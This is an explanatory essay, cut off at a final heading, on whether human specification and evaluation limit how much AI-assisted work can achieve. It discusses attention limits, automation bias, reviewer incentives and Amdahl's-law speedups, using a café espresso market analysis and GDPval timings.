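# Human judgment as a bottleneck on AI-assisted work

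## What the claim says

Human judgment is a bottleneck on AI-assisted work when the whole process can go only as fast as people decide what to produce and whether the result is good. AI systems write code, draft reports and run analyses far faster than people can, and they get better every few months. People's ability to say what they want and to tell good work from bad may be improving much more slowly, or hardly at all. If that is right, better AI eventually adds little, because work that looks finished piles up faster than people can read it.

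### One job in three parts

Suppose a company that makes espresso machines for cafés is considering selling them in Poland. A manager gives the market analysis to an AI agent, an AI system that works through a multi-step task on its own by searching, calculating, writing, and correcting its work.

The manager begins with *specification*, which means deciding what she wants and stating it well enough for someone else, or an AI, to do it. If she writes only "analyse the Polish market", the agent has to decide whether the market includes hotels, offices and second-hand machines, and whether the company wants to know if it should open a warehouse next spring or if Poland deserves another look in five years.

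*Execution* is producing a candidate output, meaning one that nobody yet knows the worth of. The agent looks up import statistics, counts cafés, builds a spreadsheet and drafts a ten-page memo, which is the candidate output.

*Evaluation* means deciding whether an output is correct, good and fit for its purpose. For example, the manager traces a sales figure back to its source and notices that the café count includes bakeries. *Verification* is the part of evaluation that establishes whether the output is correct. A memo about demand can have every number right and still be unfit for its purpose if the board wanted to know about servicing costs. The manager may not realize that servicing costs matter until she reads a draft that leaves them out, and then she rewrites the brief.

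The distinction between producing and judging is usable across an economy but blurry for any single task. Gan (2026), in *Execution and Evaluation*, scored all 19,265 task statements in O*NET, a US database of occupations, for how much of each task is execution. On a random sample of 200 statements, the scores correlated 0.81 with the average of four human coders, but the coders disagreed substantially. Gan's scheme has no separate category for specification. *The Novelty Bottleneck* (2026) gives a good reason to keep one, namely that people who can check perfectly whether an answer is right may still not know what the right answer would be.

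### Two meanings of judgment

Specification and evaluation together make up judgment in the broad sense, but economists often use the word more narrowly. *Prediction, Judgment and Complexity* (Agrawal, Gans and Goldfarb, 2018) treats AI as a cheap way of making predictions, and uses "judgment" for the effort of determining payoffs, meaning how good or bad each outcome of a decision would be. In the paper's example, a bank sees a card transaction and cannot be sure whether it is fraudulent. A prediction gives the odds of fraud, but to act on them the bank also needs to know how much it loses by refusing an honest customer and how much by approving a thief, and someone has to work that out.

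The espresso company is in the same position. Suppose the memo puts the chance of a successful launch at 60 percent, a success would earn 1 million euros, and a failure would lose 2 million. Entry then loses money on average (0.6 × 1 − 0.4 × 2 = −0.2 million). If a failure would lose only 1 million, entry makes money on average at the same odds (+0.2 million). Non-financial losses are harder to weigh. The owners might mind a public flop in Warsaw far more than the accounts suggest, and no trade statistics contain that.

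The other meaning is the skill of assessing work. A senior analyst who glances at the café count and says it looks too high is using this skill. A person can have one kind of judgment without the other. The founder may know exactly what a failed launch would cost but miss the bakeries in the count, while the analyst who spots them shouldn't be the one to tell the founder how much risk to take. AI probably affects the two kinds differently. A company can train a checker, human or machine, on old memos whose errors have since come to light, but it has no similar record of correct answers about how much risk to take, because that depends on what the owners want.

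### How the argument developed

The oldest part of the argument is about reading time. In *Designing Organizations for an Information-Rich World*, Simon (1971) argued that information consumes attention as rabbits consume lettuce, so a world rich in information is short of attention. Most of the burden falls on the reader. Simon suggested that friends include their reading time when working out what the *New York Times* cost them, and the result alarmed them, although they didn't cancel their subscriptions.

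Simon drew a design rule from the scarcity of attention: a computer system or a new department relieves the rest of an organisation only if it absorbs more information than it produces (quoted on the economics blog Conversable Economist, 2015). An agent that reads forty trade reports and returns one page meets this rule, but one that returns ten rival memos because memos are now easy to produce may well fail it. Simon's argument explains why evaluating work uses up scarce attention. It does not establish whether a manager with enough time could tell a good memo from a bad one.

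Agrawal and colleagues then added a cost of judgment, by which they mean working out payoffs, to the theory of decisions, and assumed in a footnote that only humans can do it. That assumption looked less safe by 2026. In *Some Simple Economics of AGI*, Catalini, Hui and Wu (2026) argue that agents increasingly take over the judgment that earlier models reserved for people. They still think people limit growth, but through their capacity to verify what agents have done, which they think is constrained by human cognition and slow feedback from the world.

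The worry about verification has grown as agents have become able to do more. *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, November 2026) updated the measurements of METR, a nonprofit that rates tasks by how long they take a person. *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work* (Faisal, 2026) reports that the best models can now finish tasks that take a person about a working week, and that this length doubles roughly every 3.6 months.

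AI agents still often fail at everyday work. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) estimates that in October agents completed 46 percent of the company's two-to-four-hour research tasks on their own, up from 23 percent in March, and 35 percent of its four-to-eight-hour tasks. Naam, in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, calculates from OpenAI's data that agents reach 80 percent success only on tasks of about 16 minutes, even after adjusting upward for ambiguous or impossible assignments and faulty tools. IBTimes UK's *OpenAI Launches GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol in ChatGPT Work* (2026) describes a test of choosing the right figures from real spreadsheets and reports, in which GPT-6.2 Astra answered 62.5 percent of the questions correctly on all five attempts. Hong (2026), in *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*, tried six models on the ordinary work of the research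 group Epoch AI, and none met the group's standard for employees.

When AI agents succeed at 46 percent of tasks, someone still has to find out which ones. That can take a while. TechRadar's *OpenAI claims AI agents now complete nearly half of two-to-four-hour research tasks* (2026) notes that assignments that look complete can contain mistakes that take people substantial effort to correct.

### Three claims that travel together

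Arguments about the bottleneck tend to run three claims together:

- (a) Human judgment improves slowly as AI improves.
- (b) Judgment therefore limits how much AI-assisted work can achieve in total.
- (c) AI cannot supply the judgment itself.

Each can be true while the others are false.

Slow judgment (a) does no harm where people hardly need to judge. If software can compare every figure in a memo with its source, a company can order a thousand memos without its managers having to check numbers any faster. Gan works through an intermediate case. Suppose machines can do a fifth of the checking and people have time for half of the rest. Then 60 percent of outputs get checked (0.2 + 0.8 × 0.5). If the number of outputs doubles and the number of people stays the same, the share falls to 40 percent (0.2 + 0.8 × 0.25). Where machines can do all of the checking, the share stays at 100 percent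 regardless of the number of outputs.

*The Instrumental Dissolution of Typing* (2026) describes another way around the bottleneck, in which organisations have AI systems check one another's work and call in people only for uncertain or high-stakes decisions. Human judgment is still as slow, but it no longer delays much of the work, provided the AI checking is reliable. Catalini and colleagues doubt that it would be, because AI systems with the same blind spots will miss the same errors.

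The limit in (b) can hold even when judgment is improving quickly. If AI help lets the manager review three memos a day instead of one, but the agent goes from writing one a day to thirty, her reviewing is still the constraint. The "therefore" in (b) is wrong in that case, even though the limit is real.

Claim (b) can also hold if AI is good at judging. Gan assumes that some evaluation stays with people because firms cannot fully delegate certification, liability and ownership of the decision. If the board requires a named director to sign the market analysis, and the director refuses to sign anything unread, the director's reading speed limits the company even if an AI reviewer would have caught more errors.

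AI might also be unable to supply some piece of judgment (c), yet this might delay the work very little. Perhaps only the owners can say how much risk they want to run. They might decide in an afternoon, faster than they once could, because an AI lays out the consequences. The same answer would then apply to Poland, Portugal and the next forty memos.

Even together, (a) and (c) do not imply (b), because the argument also needs the demand for judgment to grow with the amount of work. *The Novelty Bottleneck* makes that premise explicit. In its model, a job of size *E* that is both novel and hard to check automatically takes human effort in proportion to (ν + *c*) × *E*, where ν is how novel the job is and *c* is the effort of reviewing it. Automatic checking reduces *c* but does not remove ν, because someone still has to specify the novel part, so human effort still grows in proportion to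 the size of the job. For routine work that a machine can check, human effort in the model stays roughly constant. The argument therefore depends heavily on how novel real work is, and a company's fortieth market analysis can presumably reuse most of its brief from earlier ones.

"Achieve" in (b) also needs care. A company can send out memos that nobody has read. If it does, no human limit applies to the volume, but people have reason to trust a smaller share of it. Catalini and colleagues expect competition to push firms toward doing this, so the defensible version of (b) is about useful work rather than the quantity of output.

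### What would count as evidence

To test whether judgment improves slowly (a), researchers would have to follow people doing the same kind of briefing or reviewing through several years of AI progress, using the latest AI aids, and count what they get right per hour. Comparisons between AI and human scores do not do this. Margondai, Rader and colleagues (2026) write in *Faster AI, Uneven Frontier* that AI is improving against a human baseline that does not improve at all, but such baselines are mostly scores and completion times that researchers recorded once, so they could hardly have changed.

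The most direct experiment for testing the limit on output (b) is to add capacity in one place at a time. If judgment limits output, adding reviewers should greatly increase the amount of accepted work, while adding agents should increase it only a little. People should also start to spend a larger share of their working time specifying and checking. Margondai and colleagues find this shift in experiments but barely at all in labour-market data. *Metacognitive Scaffolds Create Productive Friction for AI-Assisted Knowledge Work* (2026) cites a large field experiment in which knowledge workers saved time without detectably changing their mix of tasks. The scant evidence of a shift outside the laboratory counts against (b) as a description of ordinary offices so far. It is weaker evidence about teams that run agents all day, where the limit ought to appear first.

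Researchers can test (c) by having people and AI judge the same things and comparing how well they do. Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026) reports two tests of roughly this kind. In one, models designed new evaluations of AI systems, and METR's staff considered none of them useful. In the other, models scored philosophical arguments and did worse than people. *AI agents can't yet do open-ended AI research* describes an experiment in which researchers gave agents six days and thousands of dollars' worth of computing and model access to answer the main research questions of two unpublished papers. The papers' own authors rejected both results. After spending more than a hundred hours with the agents' logs, the researchers concluded that the agents lacked the judgment for the work.

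Two papers are a tiny sample, and all of these results are about what models did in 2026, whereas (c) is a claim about what AI cannot do. The results also bear mainly on skills, such as designing a useful test, scoring an argument, or choosing a promising line of research. Payoffs are harder to test this way, because the owners of the espresso company are themselves the standard for what they want. The closest test would be to show them an AI's account of their priorities and see whether, after some thought, they accept it as their own.

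## Why human judgment may improve slowly

The case that human judgment improves slowly (a) usually starts with the brain. It has four premises:

- People can take in and act on only so much information per second, and better AI does not raise that limit.
- Skilled judges cannot write down much of what they know, so every new judge has to learn it.
- People learn to judge by finding out how earlier judgments turned out, which can take years.
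- People pay less attention to work that is nearly always right.

All four describe one person working unaided. They support conclusions about a company only if tools and colleagues don't get around these limits.

### How much a person can take in

*The Unbearable Slowness of Being* (Zheng and Meister, 2024) reviews measurements from most of the past century and puts the information rate of human behaviour at about 10 bits per second. A bit is the information in the answer to a yes-or-no question when both answers are equally likely. The paper calculates the rate from the number of different things a person could have done in a given time, counting only differences that matter to the task. An advanced typist types 120 words a minute, or 10 characters a second. English is so predictable that each character carries only about one bit, so the typist produces about 10 bits per second. How hard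 the typist hits the keys doesn't count because it doesn't change the text.

Zheng and Meister also looked at tasks that separate seeing from moving, because slow fingers might explain that figure. In blindfolded speedcubing, a competitor studies a scrambled Rubik's cube, puts on a blindfold and solves it from memory. One record holder studied the cube for about 5.5 seconds. The cube has roughly 2⁶⁵ possible arrangements, so the record holder took in 65 bits, or 11.8 bits per second.

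The figure of 10 bits per second is a rounded summary of estimates that vary widely. The same review gives about 5 bits per second for choosing between responses in the laboratory and 28 to 45 for reading. The result also depends on what researchers count. *What Needs to be Known in Order to Perform a Meaningful Scientific Comparison Between Animal Communications and Human Spoken Language* (2025) gives figures for speech of about 39 bits per second counted by its sounds and about 13 counted by its words. *The Capacity of Cognitive Control Estimated from a Perceptual Decision Making Task* (Wu, Dufford and colleagues, 2016) estimates the capacity for selecting and prioritising information at 3 to 4 bits per second, based on experiments that varied how uncertain a stimulus was and how long people saw it. Zimmer (2024) reported in the *New York Times* that the neuroscientist Britton Sauerbrei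 objected that the 10-bit estimate leaves out the unconscious signals that control movement, but accepted it for conscious tasks, which include reviewing a memo.

The reading figures, which are the most useful ones here, come to about 340 to 540 words a minute, assuming five characters a word and one bit a character. At that rate, a ten-page memo of 4,000 words takes between 7 and 12 minutes to read. If an agent wrote thirty of these a day, the espresso company's manager would need roughly four to six hours to read them, not counting time to check their numbers.

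Converting bits per second into judgments per day is harder. The manager's decision to accept or reject a memo carries at most one bit, yet it may take her all afternoon. Jiang (2026), in *More Electrodes, Faster Minds?*, points out that the 10-bit measure covers only high-level choices that show up in behaviour, and that a faster internal stream of plans might exist. Jiang adds that a few words can convey a great deal between people who share a language and a history. If the manager writes "servicing costs?" in the margin, an analyst who knows the business may rewrite half the memo. So a person's rate in bits could stay fixed while the value of each bit rises, for instance if someone puts the doubtful figures on the first page.

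Working memory is a separate limit. *Artificial Stupidity* cites the psychologist George Miller's estimate that people can hold seven items in mind, give or take two. It also describes Hick's law, under which the time to make a choice rises in proportion to the uncertainty among the options. Going from two equally likely options to four adds as much time as going from four to eight. A manager choosing among ten rival memos can't hold them all in her head, so she has to take notes or reject some on a quick impression.

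Patent examiners get fewer hours for each application when they are promoted. *Flow-by-Flow* (Naito, 2026) cites research finding that after such promotions examiners search less and grant more patents, and that the patents they grant are less likely to be valid. These examiners are experienced, and if anything their promotion should mean they are good at the job, so the finding suggests that experience does not fully make up for lost time.

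### What people know but cannot write down

The senior analyst who says the café count looks too high may not be able to explain why. Perhaps she has seen dozens of such counts but remembers few of them. This kind of knowledge is called tacit, and a company can't put it in a handbook for the next analyst.

Jiang argues that even a perfect connection to the brain would not let anyone copy some skills directly. A person learns to ride a bicycle by repeatedly making an error, sensing it and correcting it, until brain, body and bicycle work together. A pianist's brain activity would be of little use to someone with different hands. Jiang applies this only to bodily skills and leaves open whether purely verbal knowledge could be copied directly. Spotting a bad café count is probably closer to verbal knowledge than to cycling, so the argument applies to it only in part.

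Tacit knowledge is also less of an obstacle to training a machine than to training a colleague. *Why I'm optimistic about our alignment approach* (Leike, 2022), written while Leike worked at OpenAI, describes how the company trained its InstructGPT model on about 50,000 human comparisons between answers. A person making such a comparison has to say which answer is better, but not why. The analyst could likewise mark a few thousand counts as plausible or suspicious without stating a rule. Tacit knowledge therefore supports the claim that people acquire judgment slowly much more strongly than it supports the claim that AI can't supply it (c).

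### Waiting for results

More computing power lets an agent write the Polish market analysis in minutes instead of hours, but the company still needs two years of trading to find out whether the analysis was right. If the manager makes one such decision a year, she will have seen the results of perhaps eight after a decade.

The company can learn far more by opening in twenty towns at once than in one, but it still has to wait two years for the results. Much other work has hardly any delay. A programmer who runs a program that crashes, for example, finds out within seconds. Feedback delay is therefore a strong reason to expect slow learning about strategy or drug safety, but a weak reason to expect it in most everyday programming.

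People can't learn from results they never see. If the company turns Portugal down, nobody will find out how Portugal would have gone. Missed errors also deprive people of feedback. Naito supposes that *V* outputs each contain an error with probability *p*, and that reviewers detect an error with probability *d*. On average, the organisation then sees *V* × *p* × *d* errors and misses *V* × *p* × (1 − *d*). If a hundred memos out of a thousand are wrong, a reviewer who catches ninety reports a serious problem, while one who catches ten reports that the agent is doing fairly well and so has less reason to improve.

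### Watching a system that is nearly always right

Psychologists have studied three ways in which people fail at this job. The simplest is *lapses of vigilance*, in which people watching for rare signals tend to detect fewer of them the longer they watch. Margondai and colleagues cite research which found that automation left airline pilots' manual skills largely intact but made them worse at keeping track of the situation, diagnosing failures and deciding what to do next. The pilots' minds also wandered more.

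The second failure is *missing rare targets*. Somebody who has read two hundred correct figures expects the next to be correct and looks at it less closely. Naito cites studies in which people check less when errors are rare and miss a larger share of them. This can happen even to a well-rested reviewer, so shorter shifts won't eliminate it.

*Automation bias* is the tendency to accept a machine's recommendation even when other evidence is against it. Collins's *Human-AI collaboration* discusses an experiment by Fabrizio Dell'Acqua in which recruiters assessed résumés with the help of AI systems of different quality. Recruiters with the better system spent less time on each résumé, followed its recommendations blindly and did not improve over time. Those with a weaker system, which was right 75 percent of the time, stayed more alert and critical, and got better at the work.

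A recruiter can reasonably follow a good AI system. If the AI is right more often than the recruiter, overruling it at random makes decisions worse. Following it does harm when it makes errors that an attentive recruiter would have caught.

It is also unclear how much of this comes from the limits of the brain rather than from weak incentives. *When Thinking Pays Off* (2025) reports an experiment in which people relied too heavily on AI, largely because nothing rewarded them for checking it. Bonuses that adapted to the situation improved the joint performance of people and AI, but they also made the work more mentally demanding, so people completed fewer tasks. The bonuses sometimes led people to rely less on the AI even when it was clearly better.

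#### When fewer errors get through anyway

A reviewer can become less attentive without letting more errors through, if the AI also makes fewer errors. The number of errors that get through is the number of outputs times the AI's error rate times the share of errors the reviewer misses. Suppose the espresso company's agent produces 1,000 figures, 10 percent of them wrong, and a careful reviewer misses 5 percent of the wrong ones, so five get through. If a new agent cuts the error rate tenfold, only 10 of the 1,000 figures are wrong, and the reviewer could miss half of them and still let only five through.

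| Case | Figures | Wrong figures | Share the reviewer misses | Errors that escape |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Old agent | 1,000 | 100 | 5% | 5 |
| New agent, less attentive reviewer | 1,000 | 10 | 30% | 3 |
| New agent, inattentive reviewer | 1,000 | 10 | 60% | 6 |
| New agent, ten times the output | 10,000 | 100 | 30% | 30 |

When the AI's error rate falls tenfold and output stays the same, more errors escape only if the reviewer's miss rate rises more than tenfold, which here means from 5 percent to above 50 percent. If the reviewer already missed more than 10 percent of errors, escaped errors could not rise, because the miss rate cannot exceed 100 percent. In that case, fewer errors would escape with the new agent than before even if the company stopped reviewing its work.

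If the number of figures grows tenfold, any rise in the miss rate means more uncaught errors in total, even though the share of figures that are wrong and uncaught still falls from 5 in 1,000 to 3 in 1,000. Someone reading one memo cares about the share, but a hospital system or a regulator may care about the total, as Naito argues for fields where single errors do severe harm. The example also treats all errors as equal, though the ones a better agent still makes may well be the subtle ones.

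### Paying people to stay alert

In the example, the careful reviewer caught 95 errors in the old agent's 1,000 figures. With the new agent, the less attentive reviewer catches 7 in 1,000. Reading the figures properly takes as long as before, so the company pays far more for each error caught.

The pay needed to keep people vigilant rises sharply as AI errors become rarer, according to a summary in the Wharton AI & Analytics Initiative's *When better AI makes oversight harder*. A company may then reasonably delay adopting the better AI, use it without oversight and accept occasional failures, or choose a less reliable system because it keeps people engaged. This can happen even when people and AI together would have produced the best result. Hamsa Bastani and Gérard Cachon, professors at the Wharton School, call this problem the human-AI contracting paradox.

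Yin, Su and Li (2026) prove a more general version in *Overcoming the Incentive Collapse Paradox*, and a simple case shows why it holds. The employer can't see how hard a reviewer works, so it pays *R* euros for each correct output. Suppose the reviewer's effort, *e*, is between 0 and 1 and equals the chance of catching an error. Suppose also that the reviewer dislikes this effort as much as losing *e*²/2 euros. The AI errs with probability *p*, so the final output is correct with probability 1 − *p*(1 − *e*). A little more effort raises expected pay at the rate *R* × *p* and the reviewer's burden at the rate *e*, so the reviewer stops at *e* = *R* × *p*.

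To get an effort of one half from the reviewer, the employer has to pay 5 euros per correct output when the AI errs 10 percent of the time, and 50 euros when it errs 1 percent of the time. The reviewer earns nearly all of that money because the AI was right. Yin and colleagues show that under any such linear scheme, the required pay grows at least in proportion to 1/*p*, where *p* is the AI's error rate. Better-designed schemes might slow the growth to the logarithm of 1/*p*, but as long as pay depends only on accuracy, the required amount still rises without limit as the error rate approaches zero.

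One proposed remedy is to plant errors. The employer makes the AI give wrong answers on a small random share of tasks whose right answers the employer already knows, and pays the reviewer a bonus for each planted error corrected. In the simple case, planting errors in 5 percent of tasks with a bonus of 10 euros produces an effort of one half (0.05 × 10), no matter how good the AI is. Bonuses average 25 cents per task. Planting also makes errors more common, which should help because reviewers tend to miss rare ones. However, it works only if the planted errors look like real ones, and nobody can plant an error in a judgment whose right answer is unknown.

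The model leaves out a good deal. Employers can observe some effort, such as whether a reviewer opened the sources, and many people check carefully because they would be ashamed not to. The Wharton summary argues that professional norms alone won't sustain attention when AI rarely fails, and recommends AI that is predictably strong at some tasks and predictably weak at others, so that people know what to check. Workers' beliefs about the AI also matter. *The Scaling Paradox in Human-AI Collaboration* (2026) models how workers who misjudge an AI's ability misdirect their effort, which affects whether a better AI improves the joint result.

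### Is checking easier than doing?

Leike argues that checking is generally much easier than doing. If so, people could keep up with a lot of AI output despite all these limits. Most computer scientists believe that many problems have solutions that are quick to check but slow to find. Sports fans can tell who is winning a match they could never play in. Customers can compare phones they couldn't build, and companies assess employees in far less time than the employees spend working.

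Leike's best numbers come from NeurIPS, a large machine-learning conference. Leike estimates that writing a paper takes at least 1,000 hours, while four reviews of three hours each take 12. Two committees that considered the same papers agreed on whether to accept them 77 percent of the time, but they would have agreed 62.5 percent of the time if each had accepted a quarter of the papers at random (0.25² + 0.75²). Committees can also agree and both be wrong. Leike reports higher agreement, 94 percent, on accepting the papers rated highest, so a short review probably does recognise outstanding work.

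John Wentworth, another alignment researcher, thinks that such examples come from a biased sample. The problems computer scientists have in mind belong to a class defined by how easy the solutions are to check, so checking a solution naturally looks easier than finding one. Outside that class, checking can be harder. For example, anyone can write a program that eventually stops, such as one that prints a word and ends, but no general method can tell for every program whether it will stop.

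That example is weaker evidence than it seems, because a customer who can't tell whether a program will stop can send it back and ask for a simpler one. The manager can do the same with a memo whose argument she can't follow, as long as a clearer memo would serve the same purpose.

In *My AI Model Delta Compared To Christiano*, which sets out a disagreement with the alignment researcher Paul Christiano, Wentworth considers household purchases such as a keyboard, a water bottle and a refrigerator, and expects most of them to have flaws that a buyer wouldn't notice. Buyers check only for the problems they think of. Leike concedes something similar about nutritional supplements, which often lack the ingredients on the label because customers have no laboratory to test them. Even if all of Wentworth's purchases are flawed, they may still be much better than anything their owner could have made,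 so checking a product can be easier than making it and still be difficult.

The two sides also have different tasks in mind. Checking is relatively easy when:

- the requirements are clear beforehand, as in a Sudoku
- someone can try the thing out and see whether it works
- finding one flaw is enough to settle the matter

Checking work gets harder when the checker has to rule out every flaw, doesn't know what to look for, or is dealing with someone who is hiding something. Wei observes in *Asymmetry of verification and verifier's law* that a site like Instagram takes engineers years to build but a user very little time to check. A user can quickly check that the site works, but not that it is secure, because an attacker needs only one hole and the checker has to rule out all of them. Leike accepts that deliberately deceptive work may be much harder to evaluate, and that if code must be reviewed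 before anyone runs it, rewriting it from scratch could be easier than finding a hidden flaw.

Another AI can help people judge work by pointing out bugs. In *Supervising AI on Hard Tasks*, Leike says that a person can confirm such a bug much more easily than find it unaided. But confirming the reported bugs doesn't show that there are no others, so this help is more useful for improving work than for certifying that it is correct.

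The comparison between checking and doing matters less for the bottleneck than the debate suggests, because both sides compare a person who checks with a person who does the work, and here AI does the work. Taken at face value, the NeurIPS figures imply that people need about 83 times as long to write a paper as to review it. But if an agent writes one in an hour, the 12 hours of reviewing are the slow part, even though reviewing is still far easier than writing.

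### Fixed brains have judged more before

The main objection to this argument is that people now judge far more than they did when writing was invented, even though human brains have hardly changed since. An insurer prices the risk of a million houses, and an auditor vouches for the accounts of a company with staff in forty countries. They can do this without thinking faster than a Roman merchant did because writing lets them keep track of more than seven things at once, statistics lets them learn from cases they never saw, and colleagues do most of the work.

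With random sampling, a person can judge the quality of much more work without doing much more checking. Suppose an agent has produced 10,000 figures and the manager checks 400 of them at random. If she finds 4 errors, she can be fairly confident that between roughly 0.3 and 2.5 percent of all the figures are wrong. With 10 million figures, she would still need to check only about 400 to estimate the error rate as precisely. She doesn't learn which of the unchecked figures are wrong, which is a serious problem if one of them could ruin the company. But the estimate may be enough to decide whether to trust the agent with the next batch.

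Automatic tests can replace repeated human checks for the errors they cover, because somebody writes each test once and it then runs on every new version. A person can only do one thing at a time, but a group can divide the work. Meister told Scientific American that the gap between what people's senses take in and what they do with it would be smaller if they could have 1,000 thoughts in parallel. A company of 1,000 people can have that many, although its members then spend part of their time reading one another's conclusions.

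Tools don't seem to have weakened people's own abilities much, either. Margondai and colleagues cite two reviews, of 79 and 54 classroom studies, which found that calculators improved students' problem-solving. But they also point to a difference between AI and earlier aids. People can trust a notebook to contain what they wrote in it, but they shouldn't automatically trust what an AI system produces. They spend some of the time AI saves them on checking its output.

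The objection shows that a slow brain doesn't imply a fixed capacity for judgment, but it doesn't show that the capacity grows quickly. Audit, peer review and statistical sampling took generations to develop and spread, while the length of task that AI can finish now doubles within months. AI might also help people build such tools faster, by writing the tests or helping reviewers directly, and trials of AI aids can show how much it helps.

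Naito calculates that if the work needing review grows by 30 percent a year, doubling the number of reviewers offsets only 2.6 years of growth. Even a permanent 95 percent cut in the work offsets only 11.4 years. As long as reviewing capacity grows by a constant amount each year and the work by a constant percentage, the work eventually exceeds capacity. But if better tools make capacity grow by a higher percentage than the work, reviewers never fall behind.

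Naito's model is about places, such as patent offices, where anyone may submit work and a person must answer for the decision. Unlike the espresso company, which can always order fewer memos, a patent office can't tell inventors to stop applying. In December 2025 the Japan Patent Office received 82,188 applications, about 2.7 times as many as the month before, and the trade press attributed the surge to AI-assisted drafting.

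## How far a slow human step limits the whole

Slow human judgment holds up a job more when it takes a larger share of the job's time. Computer designers faced the same problem in the 1960s, when they wanted to know how much faster a program would run if only part of it were sped up. Under Amdahl's law, named after the computer architect Gene Amdahl, the part that doesn't speed up limits how much the whole can.

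### A ten-hour job

Suppose the Polish market analysis takes ten hours, seven of execution and three of judgment. An agent that executes ten times as fast cuts execution to 0.7 hours and the whole job to 3.7 hours, making the job 2.7 times as fast. If execution took no time, the three hours of judgment would remain and the job would be 3.3 times as fast, which is the limit for an AI that only executes. If the manager also specified and evaluated 1.5 times as fast, judgment would take two hours and the limit would rise to 5 times.

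| Execution | Judgment | Whole job | Speedup |
|---|---|---|---|
| 7 hours | 3 hours | 10 hours | 1 |
| 42 minutes | 3 hours | 3.7 hours | 2.7 |
| 4 minutes | 3 hours | 3.07 hours | 3.26 |
| none | 3 hours | 3 hours | 3.33 |
| none | 2 hours | 2 hours | 5 |

If judgment takes a share *h* of the original time and execution becomes *g* times faster, the overall speedup is 1 / (*h* + (1 − *h*)/*g*). However large *g* gets, this can't exceed 1/*h*.

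The first tenfold improvement in execution saves 6.3 hours, and the second saves 38 minutes. After the first, the manager would save more time by cutting an hour from her own part than by making the agent instant.

The maximum speedup depends heavily on how much of the work is judgment. If judgment takes one of the ten hours, the work can go at most 10 times faster, and if it takes five, at most twice as fast. Delegating the work can also change judgment's share. An analyst who does everything herself needs no written brief, and she notices many errors as she goes. With an agent, somebody has to write the brief and then read the memo without having worked on it. If that raises judgment from three hours to four, the maximum speedup falls to 2.5 times.

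The manager's working hours also limit output when the agent is slow. Suppose the agent takes seven hours per memo, as the analyst did, but runs unattended. The manager can keep several agents going and spend three hours on each memo, so she finishes 3.3 memos in ten hours of her own work. Faster agents would deliver each memo sooner without increasing the number she finishes in that time.

### Reviewing professional work

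The best timings for a calculation like this come from *GDPval* (Patwardhan, Dias and colleagues, 2025), OpenAI's test of AI on professional tasks. Experienced professionals in 44 occupations wrote tasks based on their real work. Other experts in the same occupation then compared a model's work with a human expert's without being told which was which. On the 220 published tasks, an expert needed 404 minutes on average to do the work, and a grader needed 109 minutes to assess it.

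GPT-5, one of OpenAI's leading models in 2025, produced a draft in about 4.5 minutes, 90 times faster than the expert, who took 404 minutes to do the task. But the expert has to review the draft before using it, which takes 109 minutes. Patwardhan and colleagues calculated the expected time for a workflow in which the expert reviews the draft and, if it isn't good enough, does the whole task from scratch. They counted a draft as good enough only if graders preferred it to the human expert's work, which happened 39 percent of the time. The expected time is 4.5 + 109 + 0.61 × 404, or about 360 minutes, which makes the expert 1.12 times as fast as without GPT-5.

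The expert could instead keep asking for new drafts until one is good enough. This would require 1/0.39, or about 2.6, rounds on average. Each round takes 113.5 minutes, so the total is 291 minutes and the speedup is 1.39.

Trying the model once saves time only if it succeeds more than about 28 percent of the time (113.5/404), because otherwise the expert spends more time reviewing drafts than the usable ones save. The older GPT-4o succeeded 12.5 percent of the time, so using it would have slowed experts to 0.87 times their normal speed.

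Redoing every rejected draft from scratch is a harsh assumption. *Counting the Bandages* (Lijo, 2026) replaces it with a range, from no repair time to a complete redo, which puts the speedup for GPT-5 between 1.12 and 3.56. The upper figure follows from Amdahl's law. While an expert reviews every output at the measured pace, even a perfect model can't exceed 404/113.5, or 3.56, and an instant one can't exceed 3.7. Lijo contrasts this with the claim in OpenAI's announcement of the test that models work roughly 100 times faster than experts, which counts only the model's time.

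GPT-5's actual speedup was probably well inside the range. When Patwardhan and colleagues asked more experts to rate the drafts that had lost to a human's, they most often judged them acceptable but weaker. About 29 percent of the ratings were "bad" or "catastrophic". If experts redid only the drafts with those ratings and used the rest, the speedup would be about 2.2.

#### Newer models

Newer models do much better on the test. OpenAI's *Introducing GPT-5.5* gives that model a score of 84.9 percent, but this counts both wins and ties against the human expert, while the timing calculation for GPT-5 counted only wins. If a tie is good enough, and drafting and reviewing take as long as they did with GPT-5, the speedup is 2.3 with one try and 3.0 with repeated tries. With the same drafting and reviewing times, even a perfect model would give a speedup of only 3.6.

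Those are projections. The timing table in a later version of the paper by Patwardhan and colleagues still ends with GPT-5. OpenAI's *GPT-5.6* (2026) reports a rating on a variant of GDPval, but the rating is in points that can't be used in the formula. The benchmark tables in OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra* include no GDPval score.

The 109 minutes are also only a rough guide to how long reviewing takes in an office. The graders ranked two or more pieces of work on a task they hadn't set, so someone who knew the task and had one draft to read might be faster. But GDPval leaves out most of the work of specifying the task, because its requests were already complete. When Patwardhan and colleagues cut the requests to 42 percent of their length, GPT-5 did worse and struggled to work out the missing context. If writing a full request took half an hour, the ceiling would fall from 3.6 to 2.8.

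The comparison also understates how much AI could speed up the work, because companies often review human work too. If a supervisor would have spent 109 minutes reviewing the expert's own version, the job takes 513 minutes without AI, and the ceiling on the speedup is 4.5 times.

### Checking less as AI gets better

A sensible reviewer wouldn't keep spending 109 minutes on every draft. Lijo models how much checking is worthwhile. Suppose an error takes five minutes on average to find, ten minutes to repair, and 600 minutes to clean up if nobody finds it. Checking is worthwhile only while the chance of an error is above 5/(600 − 10), or about 0.85 percent. Above that threshold, the best checking time is 5 × ln(*q*/0.0085) minutes, where *q* is the chance that a draft is wrong and ln is the natural logarithm.

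If a model makes errors in 10 percent of drafts, the reviewer should spend about 12 minutes checking, but if the rate is 1 percent, less than a minute is enough. The human step therefore gets shorter as AI improves, and it limits the whole process less.

Quality doesn't rise at first as the AI improves. In Lijo's model, 0.85 percent of drafts go out with an error whether the AI errs 10 percent of the time or 1 percent, because the reviewer checks less as the AI gets better. This result depends on the assumption that the reviewer's chance of missing an error falls exponentially with time spent checking. Other detection curves give different numbers.

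The reviewer also has to know the error rate. To be 95 percent confident that it is below 0.85 percent, someone has to check 352 drafts of the same kind of work and find no errors. A company that orders one market analysis a month would need 29 years to accumulate that many. Making work easier to check, for example by linking each figure to its source, lowers the threshold even without such a record, so fewer errors get out.

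### When people change the mix of work

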